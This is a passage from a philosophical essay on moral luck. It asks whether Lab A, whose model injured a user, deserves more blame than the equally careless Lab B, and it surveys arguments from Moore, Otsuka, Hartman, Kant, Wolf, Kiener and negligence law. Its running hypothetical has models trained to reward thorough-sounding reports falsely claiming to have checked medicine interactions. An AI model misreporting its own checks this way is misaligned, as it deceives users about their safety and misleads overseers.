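If results don't count, the judge has to base the level of blame on something that was the same at both labs when they made their choices. Part of this is the risk they took, including how likely an injury was and how serious it would be. A lab that skips a week of testing when the expected harm is one serious injury deserves more blame than one that does so when the expected harm is a thousandth of that. The judge should use the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before release, since a lab shouldn't benefit from not making an estimate.

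Blame depends on why someone takes a risk as well as on how large the risk is. An ambulance driver who speeds towards a dying patient and a man who speeds to get to the cinema may endanger pedestrians equally, but only the second shows that he cares too little about them. Similarly, a developer who releases a model early to beat a rival's launch deserves more blame than one who does so to help people in a region with hardly any doctors, where the model will probably prevent more injuries than it causes, even if the expected harm is the same. The second developer might not be negligent at all.

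The reasons against taking precautions matter in the same way. If proper testing would have cost Lab A and Lab B $1 million each and cut each lab's expected harm from one serious injury to half of one, they refused to spend $2 million per injury prevented. If it would have cost each lab $500 million, they refused to spend $1 billion per injury prevented. Refusing the cheaper test shows much more indifference to users, even though the risk is the same. American law uses similar factors to decide whether someone was negligent, but here they also determine how serious the negligence was.

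On this view, Lab B will often deserve more blame than it gets with a clean record. It ran a practice that could be expected to put someone in hospital, and it had no better reason to than Lab A had. Lab A may deserve somewhat less blame than it gets, because people are angry at it partly because of one user's prescription.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Henning Jensen accepts that a negligent driver who hits a child and one who doesn't are equally culpable, but he recommends treating the lucky driver more gently in practice. Everyone takes some risks, and he thinks that blaming people merely for taking them would demand so much care that they could hardly function as moral agents.

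Setting blame by risk removes some of this worry, because most everyday risks are small and deserve little blame. A driver who glances at the radio for a second on a road that looks empty has done almost nothing wrong. Setting blame by risk also means, uncomfortably, that the driver deserves equally little blame if that glance kills a cyclist. A judge who cannot accept this has a reason to doubt that results never change blame. The two labs are an easier case for the view, since each ran a much larger risk across 200 million conversations and would deserve more blame than the driver.

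## The case that results do change blame

Many people can't accept that a driver who glances at the radio and kills a cyclist deserves almost no blame, and philosophers who believe in resultant moral luck agree with them. On this view, Lab A deserves more blame than Lab B because its carelessness put someone in intensive care, even though Lab B was just as careless.

### Guilt and resentment

The philosopher of law Michael Moore starts from how people react to harm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, people resent those who succeed in causing harm more than those who don't, and they feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves. When they are deciding what to do, they also feel that the consequences matter to the moral quality of the choice. Applied to the labs, the argument is:

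1. People feel more guilt and resentment about carelessness that injures someone than about the same carelessness that injures nobody.
2. The best explanation is that the injury makes the careless agent more blameworthy.
3. So Lab A is probably more blameworthy than Lab B.

This kind of argument depends on how well it explains resentment, and there is another explanation, which is that people infer more negligence when they see a bad result. They did so in the experiments on the mother and the toymaker, and most people who compared two equally careless agents blamed them equally. If harm itself made agents more blameworthy and people were sensitive to this, those who compared the two should still have blamed the one who caused harm more.

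Guilt is better evidence for Moore's view. An engineer at Lab A who chose the reward already knows how little she tested it, so she doesn't learn this from the injury. She will still feel far worse than the engineer who did the same at Lab B. Opponents can say it is good for her to feel worse even though she isn't more blameworthy. Moore answers that once they approve of her blaming herself more, they have no good reason to deny moral luck.

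The engineer's guilt gives Moore only weak support, because it probably mixes a true thought with a false one. The true thought is "I hurt that woman", which her counterpart at Lab B can't truthfully think. The false one is "I was a worse engineer than my counterpart". The feelings people have while deciding give Moore even less support, because an engineer who is deciding whether to run another test can only consider what might happen, and that was the same at both labs.

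### Whether the injury was a freak accident

Moore also thinks that people who endorse the control principle have confused it with a more plausible one. When they say that morality should be immune to luck, they usually mean events far from "some moral baseline of the normal". He compares two gunmen who fire identical shots. One hits his target, while a sudden, violent wind blows the other's bullet off course. The first gunman didn't control the wind either, but nobody would ordinarily say that he killed by luck or that he wasn't in control of what he did. If morality is immune only to freakish events, we can consistently blame the successful killer more.

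Lab A made a single decision to release a model for 200 million conversations. Each conversation had a 1 in 200 million chance of causing a serious injury, so the probability that the release would seriously injure at least one person was about 0.63. The injury therefore wasn't a freak event for the lab, though it was for the woman who took the tablets. Lab B's clean record, with a probability of 0.37, wasn't a freak event either.

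By contrast, a lab with an expected harm of a thousandth of an injury would have about a 0.001 chance of injuring anyone, so Moore could reasonably treat an injury as a freak accident that adds nothing to the lab's blame. It is hard to say at what probability between 0.001 and 0.63 an injury stops being a freak accident.

An injury can also come about in a freakish way. In *Moral Luck and Deviant Causation*, Bernstein imagines that an assassin shoots at a man and misses, but the shot wakes a cassowary, a large flightless bird, which mauls the man to death. Most people don't hold the assassin responsible for the death, although they do hold a drunk driver responsible for killing a pedestrian. Bernstein finds this puzzling, since chance played a part in both deaths, and doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between normal and deviant causal routes. If the bullet had bounced off a rock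 and hit the victim, the assassin would still be responsible, despite not having planned that either.

The false report led to the injury of Lab A's user in an ordinary way, because people take tablets they believe are safe. If she had instead got up to fetch a glass of water for the tablets and a crane had fallen through her kitchen ceiling, hardly anyone would blame Lab A, even though she would have stayed on the sofa without the false report. Thongbue Wongbandue's fall on his way to meet a chatbot is somewhere between these two cases. Few people think of tripping as a danger of chatbots, but an invitation to a distant meeting gives an elderly man a reason to hurry.

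Moore's distinction helps to separate the injuries a developer could be to blame for from those it couldn't, but it doesn't show that the first kind add to the developer's blame. The control principle doesn't refer to luck, so no discovery about what the word "luck" means could refute it. Robert Hartman concedes this, although he agrees with Moore that results affect blame. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, he notes that nobody controls the sunrise, yet nobody would call it lucky. He thinks the puzzle about blame and control would remain even without a good account of how people use the word "luck".

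### Gambling with other people's safety

Michael Otsuka proposes replacing the control principle with a weaker one. People are blameworthy only if they had the kind of control that would have let them avoid all blame. If they had it and didn't use it, the amount of blame they deserve can depend on what happens next.

In *Moral Luck: Optional, Not Brute* (2009), Otsuka borrows a distinction from Ronald Dworkin's work on equality. Option luck comes from risks that people choose to take, and brute luck from what they neither chose nor could avoid. A careful driver who hits a dog that runs into the road has bad brute luck and deserves no blame. A driver who knowingly speeds and hits a dog has bad option luck. Otsuka thinks she deserves more blame than an equally reckless driver who gets home without hitting anything, partly because the dead dog's owner could reasonably resent her more than the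 owner of a dog that escaped. For the labs, the argument is:

1. An agent deserves blame only if it could have avoided all blame.
2. Each lab could have avoided all blame by taking reasonable care.
3. Each lab instead gambled with its users' safety.
4. An agent who wrongly takes such a gamble can deserve more blame if it ends badly.
5. So Lab A can deserve more blame than Lab B.

The second step would fail if a developer had to eliminate every false report to be blameless, because no amount of testing could guarantee that. But reasonable care requires less. The labs could have tested for a few more weeks, released the model to a small group first, or kept it from answering questions about medicines until its reports of what it had checked matched its logs. They might have lost some customers to a rival in the meantime, but they could still have made the blameless choice. If a thief had broken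 through good security and published Lab A's untested model, the lab would have had no such choice, and on Otsuka's principle it would not be to blame for the release.

The third step is harder to apply to negligence. Otsuka's speeding driver knows she is taking a risk, whereas a negligent developer may not. A lab that skipped deception tests to save time knew it was leaving something unchecked, so it gambled on what the tests would have shown. If a lab never thought about deception, it hardly gambled, although a developer in 2026 could not easily have been so ignorant.

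Even a careful developer knows that its model will sometimes mislead people, and it could avoid that risk by never releasing anything. The injuries its model causes are therefore partly a matter of option luck too, but the developer deserves no blame for them. So a gamble exposes an agent to extra blame only if it was wrong to take.

The fourth step needs the most support. Otsuka argues that fairness doesn't rule out option moral luck, which is a good answer to the complaint that it is unfair to blame Lab A more, since both labs took the same gamble at the same odds and could have declined it. But even if a bet is fair, the loser may not have behaved worse than the winner. If two men bet their rent on a horse race and only one loses, the loser can't pay his landlord, but the two were equally foolish. The labs staked other people's health instead of their own money, which makes both labs'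 gambles much worse than the men's, but equally bad.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Otsuka's parallel may fit the scope of responsibility better than its degree. It adds that a dead dog's owner may feel more resentment, and that this may be understandable without being justified. Otsuka has answered an objection to blaming Lab A more, but has given doubters little reason to think it deserves more blame.

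### Three assassins and three developers

A different argument starts from luck in circumstances. Most philosophers in this debate accept that circumstances can affect blame but deny that results can. Moore objects that "luck is luck", so if luck is irrelevant anywhere, it is irrelevant everywhere. Hartman thinks this only restates what Moore needs to prove, and he offers an analogy instead.

He first argues that people don't deserve blame for what they would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Charles would have gambled away his family's savings in a casino if he had lost his job. He keeps his job, but an angel tells his wife, Jan, what he would have done, and she blames him for it. Charles would be bewildered. He thinks such gambling is wrong, has never done it and has never planned to, so he has nothing to repent of. If Jan can't sensibly blame him, he probably isn't blameworthy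 in the way he would have been if he had gambled.

Hartman then describes three assassins. Each makes a careful plan to kill someone and has one chance to fire:

- Sneezy has a sneezing fit and can't pull the trigger, though she would have done so otherwise.
- Off-Target fires, but a bird flies into the bullet's path.
- Bulls-Eye fires and kills her target.

Off-Target seems more blameworthy than Sneezy, even though only an allergy attack kept Sneezy from firing. Hartman finds the same pattern in Off-Target and Bulls-Eye. The assassins in each pair exercise the same agency in some sense, since Sneezy would have fired without the attack. All three have nearly the same intentions, and in each pair the worse event depends on somebody's voluntary act. Hartman concludes that if the sneeze can make a difference to blame in the first pair, that is good evidence that the bird can in the second.

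Suppose that Lab D trained its model just as carelessly as Labs A and B, but an hour before the planned release, a fire destroyed the only copy and the company closed. Lab D is like Sneezy, Lab B is like Off-Target, and Lab A is like Bulls-Eye. On Hartman's argument, if the fire makes Lab D less blameworthy than Lab B, that is evidence that the harmless prescriptions make Lab B less blameworthy than Lab A.

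Dana Nelkin replies that Sneezy may be just as blameworthy as Off-Target. One can believe that circumstances sometimes affect blame without believing that a sneeze does. The examples that convince people usually involve a bigger difference, like the one between a Nazi collaborator and a man whose employer moved him to Argentina before he could become one. But the collaborator and the expatriate are much less alike than Off-Target and Bulls-Eye, which weakens the analogy.

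Nyman develops this reply in *The parallelism argument and the problem of moral luck* (2021). She points out that Sneezy and Off-Target both want and intend to kill, while the expatriate never wants or intends to do what the collaborator does. Lab C, whose investor pulled out before it could train a model, is like the expatriate. It is easy to believe that Lab C is less blameworthy than Lab B, but Lab C never made the decisions that the other labs made, so its case is little help in comparing Lab A with Lab B. Lab D is a closer match, but it is less obvious that it deserves less blame.

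Even so, the analogy has a stronger basis with developers than with assassins. Sneezy wanted someone dead, and her sneeze didn't change that. Negligence is wrong largely because it exposes people to danger, and Lab D exposed nobody. Similarly, a man who neglects his brakes seems less blameworthy if his car won't start than if he drives it.

But Nyman has a second reply, which works even if Lab D deserves less blame than Lab B. The obvious explanation for that difference is that Lab B released a dangerous model and Lab D didn't. Lab B had the opportunity to release its model by luck, but it chose to release it. This explanation can't support a difference in blame between Lab A and Lab B, because both released a dangerous model and they differ only by luck.

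Nyman also finds the similarities weaker than they look. Lab A and Lab B actually acted alike, whereas Lab D only would have acted as Lab B did. And anyone who argues that Lab B is worse than Lab D because it brought about a worse event has already assumed that results matter.

Hartman anticipated part of this. He says his critics can't assume that people who freely do the same thing deserve the same blame, since that is the point in dispute. Nyman doesn't need that assumption. She only needs to show that whatever separates Lab D from Lab B does not also separate Lab B from Lab A, so that the difference between D and B is no evidence of one between B and A.

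Other philosophers have looked for a general line between the two kinds of luck. Rivera López (2016), in *How to Reject Resultant Moral Luck Alone*, points out that luck in character, circumstances and earlier causes comes before the action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we should accept moral luck only where we couldn't hold anyone responsible without it. If we ignored everything that depended on circumstances, almost nothing would be left to judge. But we can ignore the injury and still judge how carefully Lab A tested its model. Hartman objects that this rule needs a defence.

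*What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* rejects Rivera López's argument but also separates luck in circumstances from luck in results. With luck in circumstances, we judge someone for something other than the lucky event. The fire was a matter of luck, but we judge Lab B for releasing its model. With luck in results, we would be judging Lab A for the injury, which was itself a matter of luck. Demirtas (2025), in *Drawing a Line*, also defends rejecting only resultant moral luck, arguing that results can't affect what makes someone responsible but other kinds of luck can.

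Nyman (2024), in *Moral Principles*, argues that people who deny moral luck must also explain how moral principles differ from the factors that, in their view, can't affect responsibility. Nobody controls which moral principles are true, but what people deserve surely depends on them. This is a problem for the control principle in its general form, but it doesn't help a judge distinguish between the labs, because the same moral principles apply to both.

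### Kant on the liar and the truthful person

In his essay *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy*, Kant holds a liar responsible for a death that the liar was trying to prevent. This lends some support to the view that results matter, even though he says in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that success or failure doesn't change the worth of a good will.

In the essay, a murderer comes to the door looking for his intended victim. You tell him that the man isn't at home. Unknown to you, the man has slipped out, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant holds you legally accountable for the death, however little you could have foreseen it. Hartman, in *Kant Does Not Deny Resultant Moral Luck*, connects this with a more general rule in Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*:

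1. People who do exactly what duty requires don't answer for the results, good or bad.
2. People who do less than duty requires answer for the bad results.
3. Duty always requires people not to lie.
4. So the liar answers for the death, and someone who had truthfully told the murderer where the man was would not.

The essay is about legal liability, but Kant says something similar about conscience. A servant, on his master's orders, tells a visitor that the master is out. The lie lets the master slip away and commit a serious crime, which a guard sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant thinks the servant shares the guilt. Andrews Reath, a Kant scholar, explains the rule by saying that people who do their duty act on the authority of morality, whereas wrongdoers act on their own authority and take on responsibility for what follows.

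These passages don't contradict the *Groundwork*, which concerns a good will, because neither the liar nor a negligent developer is doing what duty requires. Nagel assumed that Kant would also have considered the results of a bad will irrelevant, but Hartman argues that the lying essay and the servant example count against this assumption.

The labs told no lies, so Kant's rule applies to them only if it also covers negligence. Another of his examples suggests that it might. A man pays a debt late, which bankrupts his creditor. According to students' notes of Kant's lectures, the bankruptcy counts against the debtor. Doing less than he had to is enough, even if he didn't lie or want to ruin anyone. If a developer owes its users a reasonable amount of testing, Lab A was like the late debtor, and the injury counts against it. A developer that did all the testing it owed would not be responsible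 for an injury.

One difference is that a debt has a fixed amount and a due date, while nobody can say exactly how much testing a developer owes. Under Kant's rule, a lab that tested for one day too few would be responsible for every injury, while a lab that tested just enough would be responsible for none. The rule is also harsh when an injury could not have been foreseen. If Lab A's two medicines had interacted in a way unknown to science, Kant would apparently still hold the lab responsible for the injury. Hartman would limit responsibility to foreseeable results, which seems fairer. Under that limit, Lab A would still be responsible for the injury in the original example, since false assurances about medicines can obviously lead to harm.

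Even then, Lab A might be to blame for more things without deserving more blame. Hartman finds some support in the lecture notes for the view that bad results increase blame, but he admits that Kant wrote too little to settle the question. Kant's rule gives a judge a reason to connect the injury to Lab A's negligence, but not a clear reason to blame Lab A more than Lab B.

### How much each result adds

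Steven Sverdlik challenges believers in resultant moral luck to say exactly how results affect what people deserve, in a way that fits our intuitions. The philosopher Gerald Lang offers a test case. Two malicious people, Akira and Dylan, each press a button with a sign warning that it will kill or badly hurt others. Akira's button breaks one person's arm, and Dylan's kills ten people. If results count, Dylan is more blameworthy, but it isn't clear whether he is slightly more so or many times more.

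Philosophers who think Dylan is more blameworthy disagree about why. Lang thinks the worse results make Dylan's inner state morally worse, while Hartman thinks the two agents' inner states are equally bad but Dylan is responsible for worse consequences. Lang's account is hard to apply to Lab A, because a user's prescription does not seem able to make the staff's attitude worse.

Hartman's account still leaves open how much blame results add. Suppose each lab deserves 8 units of blame for its carelessness, and every serious injury adds 4. Lab A, with one serious injury, then deserves 12 and Lab B, with none, deserves 8, which sounds reasonable. But a coach driver who deserves 1 unit for a moment of inattention would deserve 121 if the crash seriously injured 30 passengers. If a man who shoots at his neighbour, trying to kill him, and misses deserves 50, the driver would be more than twice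 as blameworthy as he is.

A better rule would have each injury add half the blame that the carelessness deserves on its own. Lab A still gets 12, but the coach driver gets only 16. A developer that wasn't at fault gets nothing, however many people are hurt. But an equally inattentive train driver who injured 200 passengers would get 101, again about twice as much as the would-be murderer. A cap could prevent this by letting results double the blame at most, but then injuries after the second would add nothing, and a third victim could fairly object to that.

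Anyone who thinks results change blame also has to say which results count. Deceptions that injured nobody are results too, and counting them would make the two labs' results more alike. Timing also matters, because one of Lab B's users may have saved a false assurance and may act on it next year. If results count, Lab B's blame could rise long after its last careless decision.

Defenders can fairly reply that nobody can measure exactly how much malice adds to blame either, and no one concludes that malice is irrelevant. Philosophers who judge only by risk and motive also have to weigh the two without an exact measure. But it is clear why malice should matter and that it increases blame. The simplest rules for counting results, by contrast, give answers that few people would accept, and the revisions to those rules seem to serve no purpose except to avoid those answers. Until someone finds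 a better rule, a judge who gives results some weight has little basis for blaming the labs very differently.

### A duty to blame less

Accepting moral luck need not make people blame more harshly. Hartman argues in *Moral Luck and the Imperfect Duty to Spare Blame* that luck can increase the blame people deserve, but that others have an imperfect duty to spare them. This means others must withhold deserved blame at least sometimes, but have some choice about when.

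Hartman's argument applies to angry blame, which in his view aims at payback. He borrows Kant's test of asking whether one could rationally want everyone to follow a rule, in this case the rule of always giving wrongdoers all the angry blame they deserve. Everybody does wrong fairly often, and most people would have done worse things with worse luck. Everybody also needs good relationships, which could not survive so much anger. So nobody could rationally want everyone to follow that rule, since they would need mercy themselves.

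Hartman considers the objection that mercy could be arbitrary. Four friends each promise to collect Bill from the airport on different days, and all four let him down and are equally blameworthy. Bill forgives three of them and is angry only with Dan. Hartman thinks that unless Bill always picks on Dan, Dan has no complaint, because he gets what he deserves. Sand and Klenk, who think that equally blameworthy people should normally receive equal blame, would presumably side with Dan. Their view seems better for a newspaper that forgives three careless labs and attacks a fourth, because a newspaper influences how thousands of other people treat those labs.

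Even if Lab A's user spares the company her anger and doesn't seek payback, she can still tell it that it wronged her, ask it to put things right, and stop trusting its model. The duty to spare the lab anger also doesn't give a regulator an excuse to drop a case, since it concerns how people treat each other and not what the state should punish.

A company has no friendships to lose, so the duty makes most sense if it is owed to the people who work there. The engineers at Lab B have an especially good reason to be lenient toward their counterparts at Lab A, since they took the same shortcuts and a Lab B user could easily have been injured too.

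## What a developer owes after an injury besides blame

Lab A's model put a woman in intensive care, and she can reasonably expect to hear from the lab. Lab B's engineers may feel for their counterparts at Lab A, but their model has no such victim. Several philosophers who think the two labs are equally blameworthy accept this difference, because an injury can change what an agent should feel and do without changing how much blame the agent deserves.

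### Agent-regret

In an essay reprinted on the website Information Philosopher, Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams says the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one beside him in the cab. A spectator regrets that the child died, while the driver regrets that he killed the child and keeps thinking of how he might have acted otherwise. Williams called this agent-regret. People can feel it only about things they did or took part in, and it may lead them to try to make amends, if only symbolically.

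Friends will tell the driver that it wasn't his fault, and Williams thinks they are right to. But they would have doubts about a driver who needed no comforting.

Lab A's engineers are in a worse position than the lorry driver because they were careless. The engineers at both labs have reason to feel guilty about their carelessness, but only those at Lab A also have reason for agent-regret.

### Taking responsibility for more than one's fault

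In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) returns to the two drivers with neglected brakes. The one who kills a child has nightmares, can't drive for weeks and feels he must do something for the family. The other gets home safely and reads about the accident in the next morning's paper. He realises he could have been that driver, immediately books a brake repair and never neglects his brakes again. But he has no nightmares and drives that same day.

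Both reactions seem healthy. We would be appalled if the first driver were calm, and worried if the second had nightmares. Yet Wolf also holds that equal fault deserves equal blame, so she has to explain why the first driver should feel worse.

Wolf's explanation is a virtue that she says has no name. People who have it take more responsibility for the results of their actions than an impartial observer would assign to them. Someone with this virtue who breaks a vase offers to pay for it even if it is unclear whether he was at fault. If a bystander made the same offer, the owner might be grateful but puzzled. Wolf thinks the virtue is partly a kind of generosity and partly a healthy acceptance that people affect each other by accident as well as on purpose. She adds that people can overdo it by taking responsibility for harms that have too little to do with them.

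Wolf also imagines the first driver telling himself that he is no worse than thousands of other people who are just as negligent. He may be right, but Wolf finds it disturbing that he treats the child's death as having so little to do with him. Lab A would make the same mistake if it told the woman in intensive care that its model deceives people no more often than Lab B's. A regulator can use that fact to compare the labs, but it is not an adequate response to her.

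Margaret Urban Walker rejects the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view as the claim that our "responsibilities outrun control". Nobody controls what their friends will need, but a dependable friend helps anyway. If people accepted responsibility only for what they controlled, nobody could rely on them for the caring, healing and cleaning up that every life depends on. The encyclopedia replies that people who deny resultant moral luck can still accept a duty to minimise the risk of harm.

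That reply covers only what Lab A should have done before the injury. But someone who denies moral luck can also accept duties to help afterwards, because a duty to help doesn't have to come from blame. For example, a woman can have a duty to drive a sick friend to hospital even if she didn't make him ill. Walker's argument is a good reason to think that Lab A now has duties it didn't choose, but not that it is more blameworthy than Lab B.

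### Self-blame and blameworthiness

Darren Domsky objects that Wolf explains too little. We may want the driver who killed the child to blame himself more, but we also judge him more blameworthy, and the virtue Wolf describes doesn't explain that judgement. Moore's argument from guilt also counts against Wolf, and Moore denies that people commonly mistake agent-regret for guilt.

Wolf's article contains an answer to Moore. No principle fixes exactly how much guilt a given degree of blameworthiness calls for, so how bad a person should feel must also depend on other things, including the harm the person caused. The first driver can therefore blame himself more than the second does without believing that he deserves more blame.

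In *Wrongdoing by Results*, Gardner (2012) agrees with Moore that results often matter morally and that people don't usually confuse the two feelings. But he finds Moore's argument circular. Extra guilt is evidence of extra blameworthiness only if the guilt is appropriate, and Moore takes it to be appropriate because the person really is more blameworthy. Feelings can also contain thoughts that the person rejects. Gardner, who grew up in Glasgow in the 1970s, says he might still feel a flicker of unease when he sees two men embrace, although he doesn't believe it's wrong.

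The experiments on the mother and the toymaker weaken Domsky's objection, since few people who saw both cases made the judgement that he wants Wolf to explain. But the experiments alone don't prove that the two labs are equally to blame. Domsky's own solution to the problem of moral luck has a similar limit. It appeals to a selfish bias, and *Doors, keys, and moral luck* (2005) replies that a psychological account can at most explain how people come to be mistaken. Showing that they are mistaken still takes an argument.

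### Answering for an injury

Lab A also owes its user an answer, according to Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*. Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks that agents can be answerable for a harm even if they weren't at fault. To answer for something is to give one's reasons for acting as one did. On his account, two conditions are together enough to make an agent answerable for a harm:

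- The agent caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The agent already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

The faultless lorry driver meets both, since every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can demand an answer from him even if they already know he took every care. His answer can be short, for example that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control.

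To explain why bad luck doesn't cancel this duty, Kiener borrows another idea from Gardner. When people fail to do what they had reason to do, the reason persists and becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If parents had reason to take their children to the beach today and didn't, they have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver took precautions to keep people safe, but failed through bad luck. The next best thing is to acknowledge his part in the child's death, explain it to the parents and assure them that he took their child's safety seriously. If he dismissed the death as bad luck, his disrespect would hurt them again. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that the argument isn't conclusive.

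David Shoemaker disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so he would not hold the faultless driver answerable. The dispute matters a great deal to a developer that tested its model properly and still injured someone, but less to Lab A, whose careless decisions reflected its judgement.

Many people can be answerable for the same injury. Kiener's list for a self-driving car crash includes software engineers, testers, compliance officers, safety consultants and the car's user. When the customer fractured his skull in the dark car park, Lab A and the pharmacy chain that used its model both became answerable to him, and neither could excuse itself by blaming the other. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer but doesn't remove it.

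This creates a practical problem, because a victim can't question everybody and it seems unfair to pick out a few. A company that comes forward solves part of the problem, since it isn't unfair to accept the company's offer. Kiener builds here on Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), which distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility.

*Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) ties the duty to answer more closely to control. If a man suddenly slaps a woman during a conversation, she can fairly ask him why, because she has good reason to think he controls his own arm. If he turns out to have had a seizure, she shouldn't blame him, but it was still fair to ask. On this account, a reasonable suspicion of control justifies the question. Kiener's driver, by contrast, owes an answer even if everyone knows the accident was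 beyond his control.

The two accounts agree more about repair. Van de Poel and Sand think the man who had the seizure should help the woman if he has hurt her badly, for instance by calling a doctor. He has this duty if he is able to make the call, even though he couldn't control his arm during the seizure. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, gives the example of people who light a bonfire with all the usual precautions and burn down a neighbour's shed. They apologise and pay for the shed, though nobody thinks they deserve blame. If people who took proper care owe this much, Lab A can hardly refuse to make repairs on the grounds that chance determined which of its users got hurt.

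### What a company can do without feelings

A company can't feel agent-regret, though the people who work for it can. Williams noticed that people sometimes pay for damage without feeling regret, only because it would be unfair to leave the victim with the cost. A company can do at least that, and the law may require it to, but Lab A owes its user more than money.

Lab A should begin by disclosing what happened. The woman may not know that the model never checked her medicines, and other users may be about to act on the same false assurance. The lab can search its logs and warn them before it has worked out who was at fault.

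Lab A's explanation to the woman should include the reasons for its decisions. It may tell her that its training rewarded reports that sounded thorough, which explains what caused the false answer. But if it also cut the tests for false reports to launch before a rival, it should tell her that too, so that she learns how the company weighed her safety. Even if nobody can explain in detail how the model produced that answer, Lab A can still explain why it released the model.

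Lab A can't express remorse in its apology, but it should name the specific fault, acknowledge that it wronged her and commit to changing how it trains and tests models. The apology should come from someone with the authority to make those changes. The virtue Wolf describes can cover such an apology, since her examples include the head of an agency who offers to take the blame for harm that the agency's practices caused. Even an apology from the chief executive is worth little if the company trains its next model in the same way.

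Repair may also require things only Lab A can provide. The injured user's doctors, for example, might need the full record of what she asked and what the model replied, with the times.

The reason to withdraw the model doesn't depend on the injury, because the model would go on deceiving people at the same rate even if it had never hurt anyone. Lab A should at least stop it from answering questions about medicines until the checks it reports match its logs. Withdrawing it completely might hurt people who depend on it for other things, so the narrower restriction could be better. Lab B has the same reason to restrict its own model.

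### What Lab B owes once it hears the news

Lab B didn't contribute to the injury, so Kiener's conditions don't make it answerable to Lab A's user. If a false belief about something serious is itself a harm, Lab B owes an answer to the 20,000 people its own model deceived, and it already owed them one before news of the injury.

A careless developer loses an excuse when it learns that another developer's model has injured someone. Suppose Wolf's second driver reads about the accident, thinks "that could have been me" and drives off without checking his brakes. He can no longer say that he hadn't got round to the check or thought much about the danger, because he has now thought about it and is driving anyway. Likewise, if Lab B learns that a false report of a check has put someone in intensive care and leaves its own model unchanged, it has made a new decision after a clear warning, and is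 at fault for that as well as for its original carelessness, even if its model never injures anyone.

One injury at another company doesn't make Lab B's model any more dangerous, but it is a good reason for Lab B to measure how often its model deceives people and work out the expected harm, if it hasn't already. If it has, Lab B could truthfully say that the injury taught it nothing new. But then it knew all along that it was likely to put someone in hospital, which is worse than not having thought about it.

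Lab B needs some time to search its logs. Suppose it has 200 million conversations a year and can therefore expect one serious injury a year. Spending a week confirming the problem adds about 0.02 expected injuries, while doing nothing for six months adds 0.5, with a 39% chance of seriously injuring at least one person. Lab B could make that first week safer by warning users that the model's reports of checks may be false.

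To decide when taking on a new responsibility becomes a duty, Van de Poel and Sand consider how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the agent is unusually able to solve it, and how closely the agent is connected with it. On each count, Lab B has a duty to act. The next injury could be as bad as the first, hardly anyone outside the company can search its logs or retrain its model, and the model is Lab B's own.

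Lab B should try to stop the false reports even if it doesn't yet know how. Van de Poel and Sand argue that people can reasonably take responsibility for something before they control it, if they can expect to gain control with effort. Their example is a woman who runs for the city council to make the traffic in her neighbourhood safer. Lab B already has far more control over its model than she has over the traffic. If it can't fix the model, it can still stop it from answering the most dangerous questions. Whether Lab B should also share the cost of Lab A's injury is a question about the whole industry.

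A judge should therefore assess the labs' conduct before and after the injury separately. If the labs were equally blameworthy up to the injury, and Lab A then repairs its model while Lab B carries on as before, Lab B becomes more blameworthy, even though only Lab A has a victim. Accepting this doesn't require believing in resultant moral luck, because the labs had the same warning and made different choices.

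### Apologies as evidence of fault

An apology by itself is weak evidence of fault, because people who break vases apologise whether or not they were careless. A judge who sees Lab A apologise and Lab B stay silent may conclude that Lab A was more careless, but Lab B had no injured person to apologise to.

An apology may even be evidence of care. Suppose 90% of careful labs apologise after an injury but only 60% of careless ones do, because the careless ones are afraid to admit anything. In the earlier example of the regulator, an injury raised the probability that a lab was careless to 0.78. If the lab then apologised, the probability would fall to 0.70. It would rise if careless labs were more likely to apologise, so the judge needs to know which kind of lab apologises more often before inferring anything from an apology.

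The facts a company admits in its apology are better evidence of negligence than the apology itself. If Lab A says that it cut its tests for deception, the judge should count that as evidence of negligence, and then ask whether Lab B cut the same tests. Blaming Lab A more because it confessed would give other developers a reason not to tell their victims anything.

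## Where the law makes injury decisive and where it does not

Lab A's admissions in an apology may be used in court. The woman in intensive care can sue the lab for negligence, and a jury may award her millions of dollars. Lab B cut the same tests and its model gave false assurances just as often, but because nobody was hurt, nobody can sue it for negligence. A consumer protection agency could act against both labs whether or not anyone was hurt. Legal systems contain both rules that require an injury and rules that don't, and they serve different purposes.

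### Why nobody can sue Lab B

To win damages for negligence, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant took an unreasonable risk and that this actually harmed her, as Herstein explains in *Legal Luck*. To establish causation, courts usually require that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that a reasonable person could have foreseen it.

Lab A's user passes the first test only if she would have skipped one of the tablets had the model told her the truth. If she would have taken both anyway, she loses her case, even though Lab A was just as careless. She easily passes the second test because the danger was obvious.

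Herstein thinks philosophers often exaggerate how much luck there is in negligence law. The foreseeability test excludes most freak consequences, and people who can foresee an outcome usually have some chance to prevent it. Under the "thin skull" rule, however, a defendant may have to pay for an injury that the victim's hidden weakness made far worse than anyone could have foreseen. If an undiagnosed condition had turned the woman's bad night into permanent kidney damage, Lab A might have to pay for that too. Damages also depend on the victim's age, income and health, so a young surgeon who can never operate again will usually get far more than a retired one with the same injury.

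Waldron (1995), in *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, asks whether a system like this can be fair. In his example, which Keating (2006) quotes in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, two drivers called Fate and Fortune both glance at an advertisement for shoes in a shop window. Fortune looks back at the road and drives on. Fate doesn't notice that the traffic has slowed, and he hits a motorcyclist, Mr Hurt, who will need a wheelchair for the rest of his life. Hurt sues for $5 million, which is modest for such an injury but enough to bankrupt Fate.

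Lapses like these are very common. Keating cites a 1970 US Department of Transportation report, which found that even "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., averaged at least nine errors in five minutes of driving.

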